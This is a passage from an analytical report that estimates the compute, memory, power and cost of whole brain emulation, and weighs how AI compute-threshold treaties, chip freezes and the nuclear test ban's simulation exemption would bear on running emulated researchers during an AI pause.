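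Zanichelli and colleagues decline to estimate the compute needed for fitting, though they call it potentially resource-intensive. The amount depends on the model, the recordings and the search method, and they found no standard benchmarks or comprehensive references. A worked example can still show which limits fitting might reach.

A fruit fly brain model with 140,000 five-compartment neurons and 50 million synapses takes 4.5 × 10^12 FLOP per simulated second in a clock-driven simulation. Suppose the modellers fit this model to an hour of recordings by gradient descent. Simulating the hour once takes 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP.

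To calculate the adjustments, the program also has to go through the simulation backwards, which requires the model's state at every step. Storing three 32-bit numbers per synapse at every step would take about 6 terabytes per simulated second, far more than a GPU holds. Programs usually save the state only at intervals and recompute the steps in between. If the first run, the recomputation and the backward pass take about the same amount of computation, each pass over the data takes 4.9 × 10^16 FLOP, and a thousand passes take 4.9 × 10^19 FLOP.

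A single H100 could do this in about eight days at its full 32-bit speed. The number of passes is a guess, but it would have to be 200 times higher for the run to reach 10^22 FLOP. Getting the recordings is a bigger obstacle, because no method yet captures single spikes from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

The next table uses the same recipe for larger brains.

| Brain | FLOP per simulated second | FLOP to fit the whole brain | Thresholds passed |
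|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 4.5 × 10^12 | 4.9 × 10^19 | None |
| Mouse | 1.1 × 10^16 | 1.2 × 10^23 | MIRI's 10^22 for approval |
| Human | 1.4 × 10^19 | 1.5 × 10^26 | MIRI's 10^24 ban, the EU's 10^25 and California's 10^26 |

Fitting the mouse model to ten hours of recordings instead of one would also exceed the 10^24 FLOP ban threshold. Sixteen H100s would need about three and a half years for the one-hour version, even if the model fitted in their memory. Event-driven simulation would cut that version's FLOP about 40-fold, bringing it back below 10^22. However, gradient descent needs the model to respond smoothly to small changes, and a neuron that jumps back to its resting voltage after a spike does not.

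Fitting neurons one at a time takes very little compute. A genetic algorithm might test 1,000 candidates in each of 100 generations against a ten-second recording, for a total of a million seconds of simulated time. For a five-compartment neuron, this takes 3.5 × 10^12 FLOP, which an H100 can perform in a fraction of a second. Even fitting 100,000 neurons as detailed as those in the Fugaku model of mouse cortex would take only around 10^20 FLOP.

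This might not be enough, because different sets of constants can produce nearly the same activity. A simulated neuron that matches its recording may therefore respond wrongly to inputs that weren't part of the experiment. Small errors in many neurons could also add up once the neurons are connected. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off, since these narrow down the constants with far less data than passive recording, which would also reduce the compute needed.

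### When fitting counts as training

Fitting matches the usual definition of training better than running an emulation does, because the program changes the model to reduce a measured error. Fitting with a genetic algorithm probably counts too, since the MIRI draft includes search methods other than gradient descent. The density of ion channels matches the draft's description of parameters because it affects how signals pass through the network, though one could object that it is a property of a cell and not a parameter of an AI. A stronger argument against applying the limits is that the model isn't an AI at all, but this would again work only for a model that performs no tasks.

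A fitting run would be easier to supervise than an emulation that learns as it runs. The recordings exist before the run starts, so the laboratory can give them to inspectors along with the code, and the run has a clear end. Under European law, the compute would count towards the 10^25 threshold if the result was a general-purpose model. A human emulation fitted as a whole could pass that threshold before it had run for a day. California's law is less likely to apply, because recordings from one brain are hardly a "broad data set".

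Nobody is likely to fit a model of a whole human brain to recordings of single neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that such recordings of the whole brain will never be feasible. Modellers would instead have to infer most of the constants from the scan. There is some evidence that this can work, since experiments on mouse cortex found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. A program that converts each measured size into a strength with a fixed formula would set 170 trillion parameters without optimising any of them, and the draft's definition of a training run would not cover it.

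To get the formula, Zanichelli and colleagues suggest training models on data from small animals, for which researchers can collect both the anatomy and the activity, and then applying the models to larger brains. This would be ordinary AI training, and its size would depend on how much animal data researchers could gather.

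## Budgeting for many emulated researchers at high speed

A single brain emulation would be a scientific landmark but would add little to the research workforce. People who want emulation for the sake of AI safety usually have in mind many emulated researchers, thinking faster than biological ones and working while governments hold AI development back. That plan needs far more hardware than a single emulation. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), a report on a meeting of thirty researchers near Oxford, emulation could help with safety because software based directly on human brains might share human values without anyone having to engineer them.

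### How many emulations the world's chips could run

The 2026 memo's central estimate is 20,000 H100-equivalents per emulation, which depends mainly on how much memory the synapses need. The memo estimates that the world's stock of AI chips will be 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. One per cent of that stock would run 20 emulations, and a thousand emulations would need 20 million H100-equivalents, or half the stock.

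The stock figure was a prediction when the memo used it. It comes from the *Compute Forecast* supplement to AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Later sales data support it. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a growth rate for computing capacity of 2.6-fold a year as of November 2026. At that rate, about 52 million would have been sold by the end of 2026, and 31 to 42 million would be running.

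Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts H100-equivalents by peak 8-bit operations and ignores memory. The stock measured this way could be a bad guide for an emulation, which needs the chips mostly for their memory. The two measures roughly agree for at least one major chip, Google's TPUv7, which counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents and has 192 gigabytes of fast memory. That is 83 gigabytes per H100-equivalent, compared with 80 for the H100 itself.

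The estimate of 20,000 H100s per emulation is less certain than the estimate of 40 million for the world's stock, because it depends on the emulation working without about 40% of its synaptic data. If no synapses are deleted, an emulation that learns needs 35,000 to 70,000 H100s, so one per cent of the stock could run between 5 and 11 emulations. Running a thousand would take between most of the world's AI chips and nearly twice as many as exist.

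A much cruder emulation might need only 10^15 FLOP/s, which a single H100 can supply at its rated speed. A thousand of these emulations would need about a thousand chips, which would have cost roughly $31 million in 2025. The table shows how many emulated researchers could run in real time at each level of detail.

| Level of detail | H100-equivalents each | Emulations on 1% of the stock | H100-equivalents for a thousand | Power for the chips |
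|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s, arithmetic only | 1 | 400,000 | 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts |
| 10^15 FLOP/s, storing 625 terabytes | 7,800 | 51 | 7.8 million | 5.5 gigawatts |
| Five compartments, event-driven, memo's central case | 20,000 | 20 | 20 million | 14 gigawatts |
| Five compartments, event-driven, no synapses deleted | 35,000 to 70,000 | 5 to 11 | 35 to 70 million | 25 to 49 gigawatts |
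| Five compartments, clock-driven | 400,000 to 1 million | 0 or 1 | 400 million to 1 billion | 280 to 700 gigawatts |
| Electrophysiology | 150 million | 0 | 150 billion | 105,000 gigawatts |

The clock-driven row uses the memo's chip count, which is high because the chips would have to read every synapse from memory 10,000 times per simulated second. The electrophysiology row divides 10^22 FLOP/s by the H100's 32-bit speed. One emulation at that level would need nearly four times the world's stock.

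Under the assumptions in the first row, a pause could easily include a thousand emulated researchers, but under those in the last row it never could on anything like present hardware. The first row is the least believable because a model of average activity leaves out the individual synapses. The second row adds the lowest storage figure quoted earlier for a human brain, which removes most of the first row's advantage.

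Emulated researchers also have to learn, and by the memo's estimate an emulation without plasticity might behave plausibly only for seconds or minutes. The budget therefore can't save memory by leaving plasticity out, and the workforce falls under whatever rule applies to emulations that learn.

### Power

The 14 gigawatts in the table is the rated power of 20 million H100s at 700 watts each. Epoch AI notes that a whole data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because of servers, networking and cooling, which would bring the total to 28 gigawatts. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 20 million chips for a thousand emulations would draw 22 gigawatts. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* describes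 10 gigawatts as roughly twice what New York City consumes.

These are upper estimates, because a chip that spends most of its time waiting for memory draws less than its rated power. Even so, a single emulation would use around 22 megawatts, while a human brain uses 20 watts.

The emulations would also have to be spread over many data centres. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre in June 2025 had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 15 emulations at the memo's central estimate. A thousand emulations would fill 67 sites of that size. The newest sites could hold more, since the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but a project on this scale would still be impossible to hide from inspectors.

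### How fast an emulation could think

Speed could make up for small numbers. Twenty emulated researchers running a thousand times faster than people would do as much thinking in a year as 20,000 people.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines a society of emulations that run at speeds like this, typically about a thousand times faster than a human. He presented the argument at the Oxford workshop. According to the Foresight Institute's summary, he assumes emulations are affordable, applies ordinary supply and demand, and predicts that most will be copies of the most productive people, working long hours for subsistence wages. Hanson thinks this age could begin in the next century. He assumes these speeds for future computers, so limits on present chips do not refute him, but they matter a great deal to anyone who wants emulations for a pause in the next decade or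 two.

The memo allows only about five times human speed. A simulator with 0.1-millisecond steps has to finish each step on every chip before starting the next, because a spike in one step can affect neurons elsewhere in the next. Each step can therefore take at most 100 microseconds in real time, or 100/N microseconds at N times human speed.

With 20,000 chips, each chip holds about 4.3 million neurons. Updating their five compartments takes about 1.5 billion FLOP per step, or 11 microseconds at the H100's 16-bit speed for this kind of work. At five times human speed, each step must finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for delivering spikes. At ten times, the limit is 10 microseconds, less than the neuron updates alone take. At a hundred times, it is one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and back. At Hanson's thousand times human speed, it is a tenth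 of a microsecond, in which light travels 20 metres through optical fibre.

The memo's ceiling seems too high, mostly because it is based on arithmetic and leaves out memory traffic. By the memo's own figures, a real-time emulation moves about 11 petabytes per second through memory if neurons fire once a second. Deleting 40% of the synapses would reduce that to 6.5. Twenty thousand H100s can manage 6 to 18 petabytes per second of scattered reads and writes, so they could run the reduced emulation at roughly 0.9 to 2.8 times human speed. If neurons fire five times a second, it would run slower than real time.

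The network imposes a similar limit. At the Oxford workshop, Michael Andregg of the hardware company Fathom Radiant argued that estimates for emulation often overlook communication, and put the price of networking equipment at ten dollars per gigabit per second. Suppose each spike takes up 4 bytes and has to reach 6% of the chips, as in CerebroSim. One simulated second then produces about 3.3 petabits of traffic. With a 400-gigabit link on each chip, 20,000 H100s can carry 8 petabits per second, enough for 2.4 times human speed. Those links would cost about $80 million at Andregg's price, compared with about $625 million for the chips, so a faster network would be affordable. Placing connected neurons on the same chip would also reduce traffic.

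If the neurons need 32-bit arithmetic, updating them takes longer, at 22 microseconds per step. This is too slow for five times human speed, even without counting the time needed to move spikes.

The memo is too strict in assuming that chips must exchange spikes at every time step. As Schöfmann and colleagues explain, chips only have to exchange spikes once per shortest synaptic delay, and can take several smaller steps in between. If a modeller divided the brain among chips so that every connection between them had a delay of at least a millisecond, the chips could exchange spikes every ten steps. That would cut the time lost to waiting but not the arithmetic or the memory traffic, so human speed or a little above it still looks like the realistic range for a five-compartment emulation on H100s.

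No large brain simulation has come close to running in real time. The Digital Brain used far simpler neurons, and even at its best speed an emulated researcher would need 65 years to do one year's work.

Small networks can run much faster than real time. The record run on Graphcore chips finished each 0.1-millisecond step in about 4.4 microseconds, including all communication, but that network has less than a millionth of the brain's neurons. Schöfmann and colleagues say that modellers hope for a hundredfold speed-up, partly because studies of long-term plasticity have to cover hours or days of activity. A human brain would need about 2.3 million Graphcore chips, so the fastest hardware would run the fewest emulated researchers.

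Neuromorphic machines offer the best prospect of running many emulations at high speed, if point neurons model the brain well enough. Each emulation would need about 1,330 of Intel's Hala Point systems, so a thousand emulations would draw 3.5 gigawatts. Nobody has linked 1,330 of these systems to run one network, so the speed Intel claims for a single system may not hold at that scale.

### The cost of an hour's thought

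At $2 per GPU-hour, 20,000 H100s cost $40,000 an hour. The memo compares this with $200 an hour for a senior knowledge worker, so an emulation running in real time would cost 200 times as much as the person. At five times human speed, each hour of thought would cost $8,000, or 40 times as much as the person. Memory traffic seems to limit the emulation to between 0.9 and 2.8 times human speed, at which an hour of thought would cost between $14,000 and $44,000.

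The price might already be higher, because Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that GPU rental prices had risen about 30% during the year. Sleep also adds to the price, so an emulated person who sleeps eight hours a night costs $60,000 per waking hour at the memo's rate. The operator could avoid this by stopping the emulation each evening and starting a rested copy in the morning, but the copy would have learned nothing from the day before.

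A thousand emulations running all year would cost about $350 billion, more than a third of what Epoch AI expects the whole industry to spend on AI chips and data centres at 2026's pace. A thousand human experts paid $200 an hour would cost $400 million for a normal working year.

Emulations compare even less favorably with AI on cost. The memo estimates that a language model can write a 2,000-word document in about 3,000 tokens for a few cents, while an emulated writer would take several hours at $40,000 an hour, or about a million times the cost. The gap may be smaller, since a model may generate many more tokens while reasoning than appear in the finished document, but even a hundredfold correction would leave a ratio of 10,000. The memo also estimates that the same chips could serve 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a frontier model, or about 200 if future models need a hundred GPUs each.

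Jacob Cannell, another speaker at the Oxford workshop, said that the total cost of an emulation, including scanning and imaging, must be no more than the cost of artificial general intelligence. On these numbers, emulation would cost more than artificial general intelligence even without the cost of scanning.

### Emulations in a capped world

If governments stopped AI companies from building better models, Cannell's condition would no longer apply in the same form, because the superior AI would not be for sale. The memo accepts that a moratorium is the best case for emulations, but it puts the chance that emulations are useful and a moratorium happens at only 1%, the product of two 10% guesses.

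Under a cap, emulated researchers would still compete with the best AI models from before the treaty, because the MIRI draft would let existing models keep running in declared facilities. They would also compete with ordinary people, who cost $200 an hour and need no scan. To be worth the money, an emulation would have to do something that neither the models nor ordinary people can do, or that nobody trusts the models to do.

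Some questions about AI safety could need one expert to work on them from start to finish, so that more staff would not help much. If a pause is likely to last five years, an emulation of that expert running at 2.8 times human speed could do 14 years of thinking in that time, for about $1.75 billion. Twenty such emulations would cost $7 billion a year, which a large government could afford if it thought the question important enough. Running thousands looks much harder to justify.

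A cap might also free some chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the AI compute running at the end of 2025. If a pause freed a tenth of all AI compute, 200 emulations could run at the memo's central estimate, and rental prices would probably fall.

Costs could also fall in other ways. Epoch AI finds that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If that trend continued and applied to memory as well as arithmetic, the cost of an hour of emulated thought would fall to a $200 hourly wage in 14 years from the optimistic $8,000, or in 20 years from $40,000. Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic, so both times are probably underestimates. Andregg said in 2023 that he expected the computing needs of emulation to fall over the next five to ten years. A treaty that also halted chip development would prevent much of this improvement.

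### Distilling an emulation into a smaller network

The other way to cut the cost is distillation, in which developers train a smaller neural network to imitate a larger system, as AI companies already do with language models. A network trained to imitate an emulated researcher might need only 10^15 FLOP/s, if Carlsmith's estimate of the compute needed to do a person's work is about right. One H100 could then run this network for about $2 an hour, a hundredth of the human wage.

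How well this would work depends on what the student learns from. One source is what the emulated person says and writes, but this provides little data. Someone who talked without stopping for 16 hours a day would produce about 53 million words in a year, and running the emulation for that year would cost $350 million. Developers would probably use the words to fine-tune an existing language model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, ten passes over the data would take around 4 × 10^20 FLOP, far below any threshold in the MIRI draft. The result would resemble the language model trained on a diary, but with much more text to learn from.

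The emulation's internal activity provides far more data. At one spike per second, 86 billion neurons produce about 400 gigabytes of spike data per simulated second. If the brain divides cleanly into regions, developers could train a small network to imitate each one and then connect the networks. In the memo, this is the case in which distillation might be fast and need little compute. Nobody knows whether the brain divides that way, or whether errors in the separate networks would add up once they were connected.

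The first few seconds of a response are probably the easiest part to imitate. Research takes months, and a short recording doesn't show how a person's beliefs and memories change over that time. The student may need to learn from months or years of emulated life. The memo raises the moral worry that producing this data means putting a person through those years.

Distillation also uses up the training allowance. It adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a measured error, so it counts as training, whereas it is unclear whether an emulation's own learning does. Suppose the student's forward pass takes 10^15 FLOP per simulated second, the backward pass takes twice that, and the developers go over the data ten times. Each second of recorded activity then takes 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, the run would need approval if it used more than about 4 days of recorded activity and would be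 banned if it used more than about 13 months. If the developers started from an existing AI model, the lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for modifying such models could apply, and they would reach it after 39 days of recorded activity. The European guidelines would usually also count the compute for running the teacher.

Regulators would have good reason to refuse an exception. A distilled researcher that ran on one chip could be copied without limit, and fifteen copies could run without inspection under the draft's sixteen-chip cap. Distillation would also have removed the link to a brain's actual mechanism, which was the reason for trusting an emulation over an ordinary AI.

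## Running emulations when chip progress is frozen

Emulating an hour of thought could get much cheaper over the next two decades if chips keep improving. Several proposals to pause AI would stop that improvement, and some would stop companies from making AI chips.

Scher and colleagues want to hold back chips because better technology weakens any fixed limit on computing power. By the estimate they cite, the FLOP needed to train an AI model to a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today, the draft's limit, would take only 10^22 in a little over four years, which sixteen H100s could do in about a week. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has since written that newer data suggest a much faster trend. A single advance can also cause a large jump. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models,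 cut the necessary operations by a factor of about seven. Better chips also reduce the power a data centre draws, which makes it easier to hide.

### Who would freeze what

The MIRI draft would restrict research on better chips but let factories keep making AI chips, with inspectors tracking each one from the factory to a declared data centre. The treaty's governing council could also cap yearly output. In their notes, Scher and colleagues consider banning production if tracking proves infeasible.

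In *We need a hardware moratorium now*, technology executive Knaan Harpaz (2026) proposes a full halt on making and selling new AI accelerators for training data centres, while existing chips keep running. Harpaz accepts that this would harm weather modelling, medical imaging and other scientific computing, and puts the economic cost in the trillions of dollars. The blog post *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* also proposes getting rid of existing chips, with governments buying out the companies and paying people to hand in their chips.

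According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stopping AI chip production would be simple because so few firms can make the chips. Factories could keep making phone chips under monitoring. Even an advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replace the AI supply chain.

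### Stopping better designs

If governments stopped only research on better chips, factories could keep making 2026 designs. An emulation would still need as many chips as it would today, but its operators could buy more of them.

A freeze on chip progress would hold emulation back less than the growth in chip speed suggests. If the trends Zanichelli and colleagues report continued for another decade, peak arithmetic would grow 240-fold, but memory bandwidth would grow only about tenfold and link bandwidth fivefold. Memory traffic and the network limit a five-compartment emulation on 20,000 H100s to at most two or three times human speed, and ten more years of progress might raise that to about ten times. With frozen designs, emulated researchers would think at roughly the speed of ordinary ones.

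In *Slowing Moore's Law*, the essayist Gwern expects that if all chip research ended, manufacturers could still reduce some waste in existing production, but prices would soon stop falling.

### Stopping production

If production stops, the existing chips gradually wear out. Scher and colleagues say an AI chip's lifecycle is typically only a few years. But owners often retire chips because newer ones do more work for the same power, so they would probably keep chips longer if there were nothing newer to buy.

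The table starts from the 2026 memo's estimate of 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Losing 25% of the stock each year corresponds to an average chip life of four years, 10% to ten years and 5% to twenty. The last column shows how long 1% of the remaining stock would be enough to run one emulation that needs 50,000 H100s.

| Chips lost each year | Stock after 5 years | Stock after 10 years | Years until 1% of the stock is too small for one emulation |
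|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31 million | 24 million | 41 |
| 10% | 24 million | 14 million | 20 |
| 25% | 9.5 million | 2.3 million | 7 |

I would treat 10% as the central case, but it is a guess.

Failures would also interrupt an emulation that was already running. If 10% of chips failed each year, a machine with 50,000 chips would lose about 14 a day, each holding the synapses of about 1.7 million neurons. After each failure, the operator would have to load the last saved state onto a replacement chip and restart the whole brain from that point, so the emulated person would forget anything that had happened since. Keeping a live duplicate of every chip's data would avoid this but double the memory needed. To keep one emulation going for a decade, the operator would need to start with 100,000 chips if the spares didn't deteriorate on the shelf, and about 143,000 if they failed as fast as the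 running ones.

Dismantling the existing stock of AI chips would not by itself make emulation impossible, because ordinary servers could still run emulations if governments spared them. The 400 servers that would fit under the MIRI cap could run a five-compartment emulation 100 to 300 times slower than real time. Running it in real time would take roughly 40,000 to 120,000 servers, which would make a very large data centre but include no AI chips. According to the blog post, governments might have to restrict more than AI chips to be sure of stopping AI, and those broader restrictions might cover these servers too.

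### Stopping new factories, or capping their output

Under the MIRI draft, member states could normally sell each other AI chips, but selling chipmaking equipment would need unanimous approval from the governing council. The rule for equipment is stricter because a factory can keep making chips for many years after a country leaves the treaty.

A freeze on new factories would barely limit emulation. Based on Epoch AI's growth figures, chipmakers will sell about 32 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If existing factories kept up that rate for ten years, the stock would reach about 120 million with 25% of chips failing each year, or 220 million with 10% failing. One per cent of that stock could then run 24 to 44 emulations that each need 50,000 chips, compared with eight today.

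Tracking chips while production continues would restrict emulation even less, since anyone running tens of thousands of chips would need a declared facility under the draft anyway. The cap on yearly output would restrict it more. Scher and colleagues want the cap to allow for replacing old chips and "modest expansion for approved applications". Replacing worn-out chips would take 4 to 10 million a year, between an eighth and a third of 2026 sales. That would keep the stock at about 40 million, and emulation projects would compete with every other permitted use for a fixed supply.

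### What 2026 hardware could run

The next table shows how much of the world's chip stock one real-time human emulation would need if chip designs stayed as they are. The fourth column assumes ten years without chip production and a 10% annual loss. The last column shows how many chips the emulation would need in 2036 if hardware trends continued instead, assuming memory capacity per chip grows as fast as memory bandwidth.

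| Level of detail | H100s for one emulation | Share of 2026 stock | Share after ten years without production | Chips needed in 2036 if progress continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity, storing 625 terabytes | 7,800 | 0.02% | 0.06% | 800 |
| Point neurons, event-driven, frozen | 20,000 to 35,000 | 0.05 to 0.09% | 0.14 to 0.25% | 2,000 to 3,500 |
| Five compartments, event-driven, with plasticity | 35,000 to 70,000 | 0.09 to 0.18% | 0.25 to 0.5% | 3,500 to 7,000 |
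| 500 compartments, event-driven, frozen | 450,000 | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2,000 to 3,500 |
| Five compartments, clock-driven | 400,000 to 1 million | 1 to 2.5% | 3 to 7% | 40,000 to 100,000 |
| Electrophysiology | 150 million | 3.7 times the stock | 11 times | 600,000 |
| Metabolome | 150 billion | 3,700 times | 11,000 times | 600 million |

The 500-compartment, electrophysiology and metabolome rows count only arithmetic at the H100's full 32-bit speed, so they are optimistic.

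A freeze makes the biggest difference at the electrophysiology level. With another decade of chip progress, one such emulation would need about 600,000 chips, which a large company could obtain. With 2026 designs, the world's entire stock of chips would run it at about a quarter of human speed. A freeze makes less detailed emulations more expensive to run but doesn't rule them out. Emulations at the metabolome level are infeasible with or without a freeze, at least for the next decade.

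A freeze would also limit the research needed to build an emulation. Aligning the images of one human brain with existing software would occupy about 6% of the 2026 stock for a year. Researchers also need to know how synapses change over hours and days, which they could study by simulating a single synapse molecule by molecule. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one such simulation would take 10,000 to 1 million H100-hours. A million simulations at the upper estimate would occupy the whole 2026 stock for nearly three years. The memo estimates that a laboratory experiment on a real neuron costs $30 to $100, so under a freeze most of this work would probably move to the laboratory.

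### Waiting for an emulation that needs better chips

One objection to pausing AI until emulated researchers are ready is that a pause strict enough to hold might also stop the chip progress that emulation depends on. Well before the current proposals, Gwern argued that emulation needs enormous computing power, and so continued progress in chips, which depends on a few very expensive factories that governments can control. Regulating the factories would therefore delay emulation, which Gwern presented as something a government might want, since many people considered emulations dangerous.

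In the same essay, Gwern argues that slower hardware progress makes emulation less likely to arrive before AI built from scratch, while slower progress in algorithms makes it more likely. Slowing both might just delay both emulation and AI. The MIRI draft treaty would slow both hardware and algorithms, so the important question for someone waiting under it is whether emulation arrives before the treaty collapses.

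The 2026 memo uses a simple model in which a moratorium has the same chance of collapsing every month. If that chance is about 5% a year, the moratorium lasts 20 years on average. It has a 47% chance of surviving the 15 years that an emulation project might take, and a 29% chance of surviving 25 years. In this model, a hardware freeze that delayed the project by ten years would cut its chance of success by about 39%, however long the project was going to take.

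Forecasts suggest that the first human brain emulation could be decades away even without a freeze. In *What are memories made of?*, a survey of neuroscientists, the median respondent expected the first emulation of a nematode worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125, with a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075. If chip production stopped at the end of 2026 and 10% of chips failed each year, about 230,000 H100-equivalents would be left in 2075, enough for three to six emulations if someone collected them all, and about 1,200 would be left in 2125. A government that wanted to restart production might need a decade or more to rebuild the industry first.

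### Whether today's stock is enough

One could argue that emulation no longer needs better chips. *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* (2019) described a K computer simulation of 6 billion neurons, covering more than a third of the area of the human cortex. It predicted that supercomputers of the 2020s, about 100 times faster, would be able to simulate the whole brain with spiking neurons. The Digital Brain and CerebroSim runs showed that this prediction was right about scale. *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024) asked whether the brain's size or its complexity would now be the bigger challenge.

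If the main obstacle to brain emulation is complexity, a hardware freeze would delay it very little. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of data a more fundamental limit than hardware, and people can improve microscopes and record from neurons without new AI chips. The distant dates in the survey also seem hard to explain by hardware alone, since any laptop could run a detailed model of a worm.

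I find this reply convincing for a small number of emulations at the five-compartment level or below, provided that chip production continues or the wait is short. It fails for a thousand emulated researchers, who could need more chips than exist, or if emulation needs the electrophysiology level. Nobody knows yet whether it does, so anyone who agrees to a freeze on the assumption that current chips are enough is taking a risk.

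### Whether better software could make up the difference

Software has already made simulations much more efficient. Event-driven updating cuts the arithmetic for a brain emulation with five compartments per neuron about 44-fold, a gain equivalent to almost seven years of growth in peak chip speed.

Further savings in arithmetic wouldn't reduce the number of chips much, because that number is set by memory, which is harder to save. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits. Adding 8 bits for the strength of the connection brings each synapse to about 5.6 bytes, and 170 trillion synapses to nearly a petabyte. That would fill the memory of 12,000 H100s, compared with 21,000 for the most compact frozen emulation in the earlier estimates. Clever ordering of the synapses could shorten the neuron addresses, since neurons connect mostly to their neighbours, but an emulation that learns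 has to store more for each synapse. Software might therefore cut the number of chips severalfold, but I see no way for it to do so a hundredfold without discarding synapses.

A treaty might also restrict emulation research. The MIRI draft targets methods that make training general-purpose AI more efficient, and a better brain simulator would not do that. But Scher and colleagues name connectomics and brain-inspired AI among the fields the treaty could restrict later if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. A successful emulation project would be strong evidence that these fields could lead there.

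### Whether other chips could stay legal

A treaty could freeze AI chips and still let companies make chips suited to emulation. Knaan Harpaz's halt covers only accelerators for AI training data centres, so a spiking-neuron machine would probably fall outside it. Making one would take very little factory capacity. Storing a human brain's synapses would take about 1.5 million of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. A standard 300-millimetre wafer fits about 2,000 of them, so the whole machine would need fewer than 1,000 wafers.

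The MIRI draft would be harder to satisfy, because Loihi 2 counts as an advanced chip under its definitions and the draft restricts research into more efficient AI chips. Dismantling the most advanced factories would rule out Loihi 2, since Intel makes it on one of its newest processes. SpiNNaker2 would be easier to keep, because its 22-nanometre process is much older and doesn't need the extreme ultraviolet machines that these proposals focus on. Older processes are also harder for a treaty to police because more manufacturers use them. Gwern cites a 2012 count of 20 manufacturers making chips at 130 nanometres and five at 20 to 22 nanometres. But both chips would mainly help point-neuron emulations.

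Memory-heavy chips would be better for more detailed emulations, but regulators would have more trouble telling them apart from AI chips. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise AI chips partly by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which is also what an emulation needs most. A designer could leave out the matrix units and replace the high-bandwidth memory with ordinary memory. The resulting chip would be poor at training AI but could still be useful for running a large language model, which also depends heavily on memory. A government worried about what existing AI models can do would have a reason to freeze that chip too.

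## How earlier bans treated simulation and other permitted uses

A treaty that froze AI chips but exempted brain emulation would have to permit one use of a technology while forbidding another. Governments have written similar exemptions into rules on nuclear explosions, fast computers and nerve agents. Some have lasted for decades, and others collapsed.

### Nuclear tests and the simulations that replaced them

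Article I of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), bars each member from carrying out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Because the article covers only explosions, a government may still model a warhead on a supercomputer, fire lasers at pellets of fusion fuel, or crush plutonium with ordinary explosives, as long as it doesn't start a self-sustaining chain reaction.

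The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) knowingly left non-explosive testing out of the ban. According to Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT*, India wanted to delete the word "explosion" so that the ban would cover laboratory tests and computer simulation. As Johnson (2009) recounts in *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks, Iran's draft of February 1996 would also have banned every kind of nuclear weapon test. Indonesia had withdrawn a similar proposal earlier that month, and the final text banned only explosions.

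A ban on simulation in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would have been close to impossible to verify, and nobody checks what weapons laboratories compute. Nuclear explosions are easier to detect because they shake the ground and can leak radioactive gas. When North Korea tested a small device in 2006, 20 of the treaty's monitoring stations detected it, although only about 60% of the network existed at the time.

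The United States used this freedom to build a large programme called stockpile stewardship, meant to keep old warheads reliable without exploding any. President Clinton ordered it in November 1993, a year after the last full American test, and the Energy Department planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year on it for ten years. Part of the money bought a series of record-breaking computers, starting with ASCI Red at Sandia National Laboratories, which passed 10^12 FLOP/s in late 1996. El Capitan, the current machine at Livermore, is more than a million times faster and has about enough memory for one human emulation that can learn. The test ban does not restrict El Capitan, but the MIRI draft treaty on AI would put it under inspection.

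Critics objected that simulation would let weapons work continue. The Western States Legal Foundation, a disarmament group, argued in the 1990s that the American programme was meant to overcome the limits a test ban would impose. India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the Conference on Disarmament in August 1996 that subcritical tests, advanced computer simulation and laser ignition would lead to a fourth generation of nuclear weapons (United Nations, *Many Countries, Despite Concerns, Could Accept Draft Test-Ban Treaty, Disarmament Conference Told*, 1996).

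They were right that the work would continue. nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), a repost of a Wall Street Journal story, describes a fusion plant under construction in Albuquerque that will subject weapon parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast. Such fusion experiments help the laboratories check old warheads and test whether new designs will work as intended.

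The exemption has helped some countries much more than others, because simulations have to be checked against real test data. The United States has data from more than 1,000 nuclear tests, and China has data from 45. According to Losey's *Experts* (2025), specialists agreed that if the United States resumed full testing, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. The exemption has probably survived partly because it suits the country with the most data.

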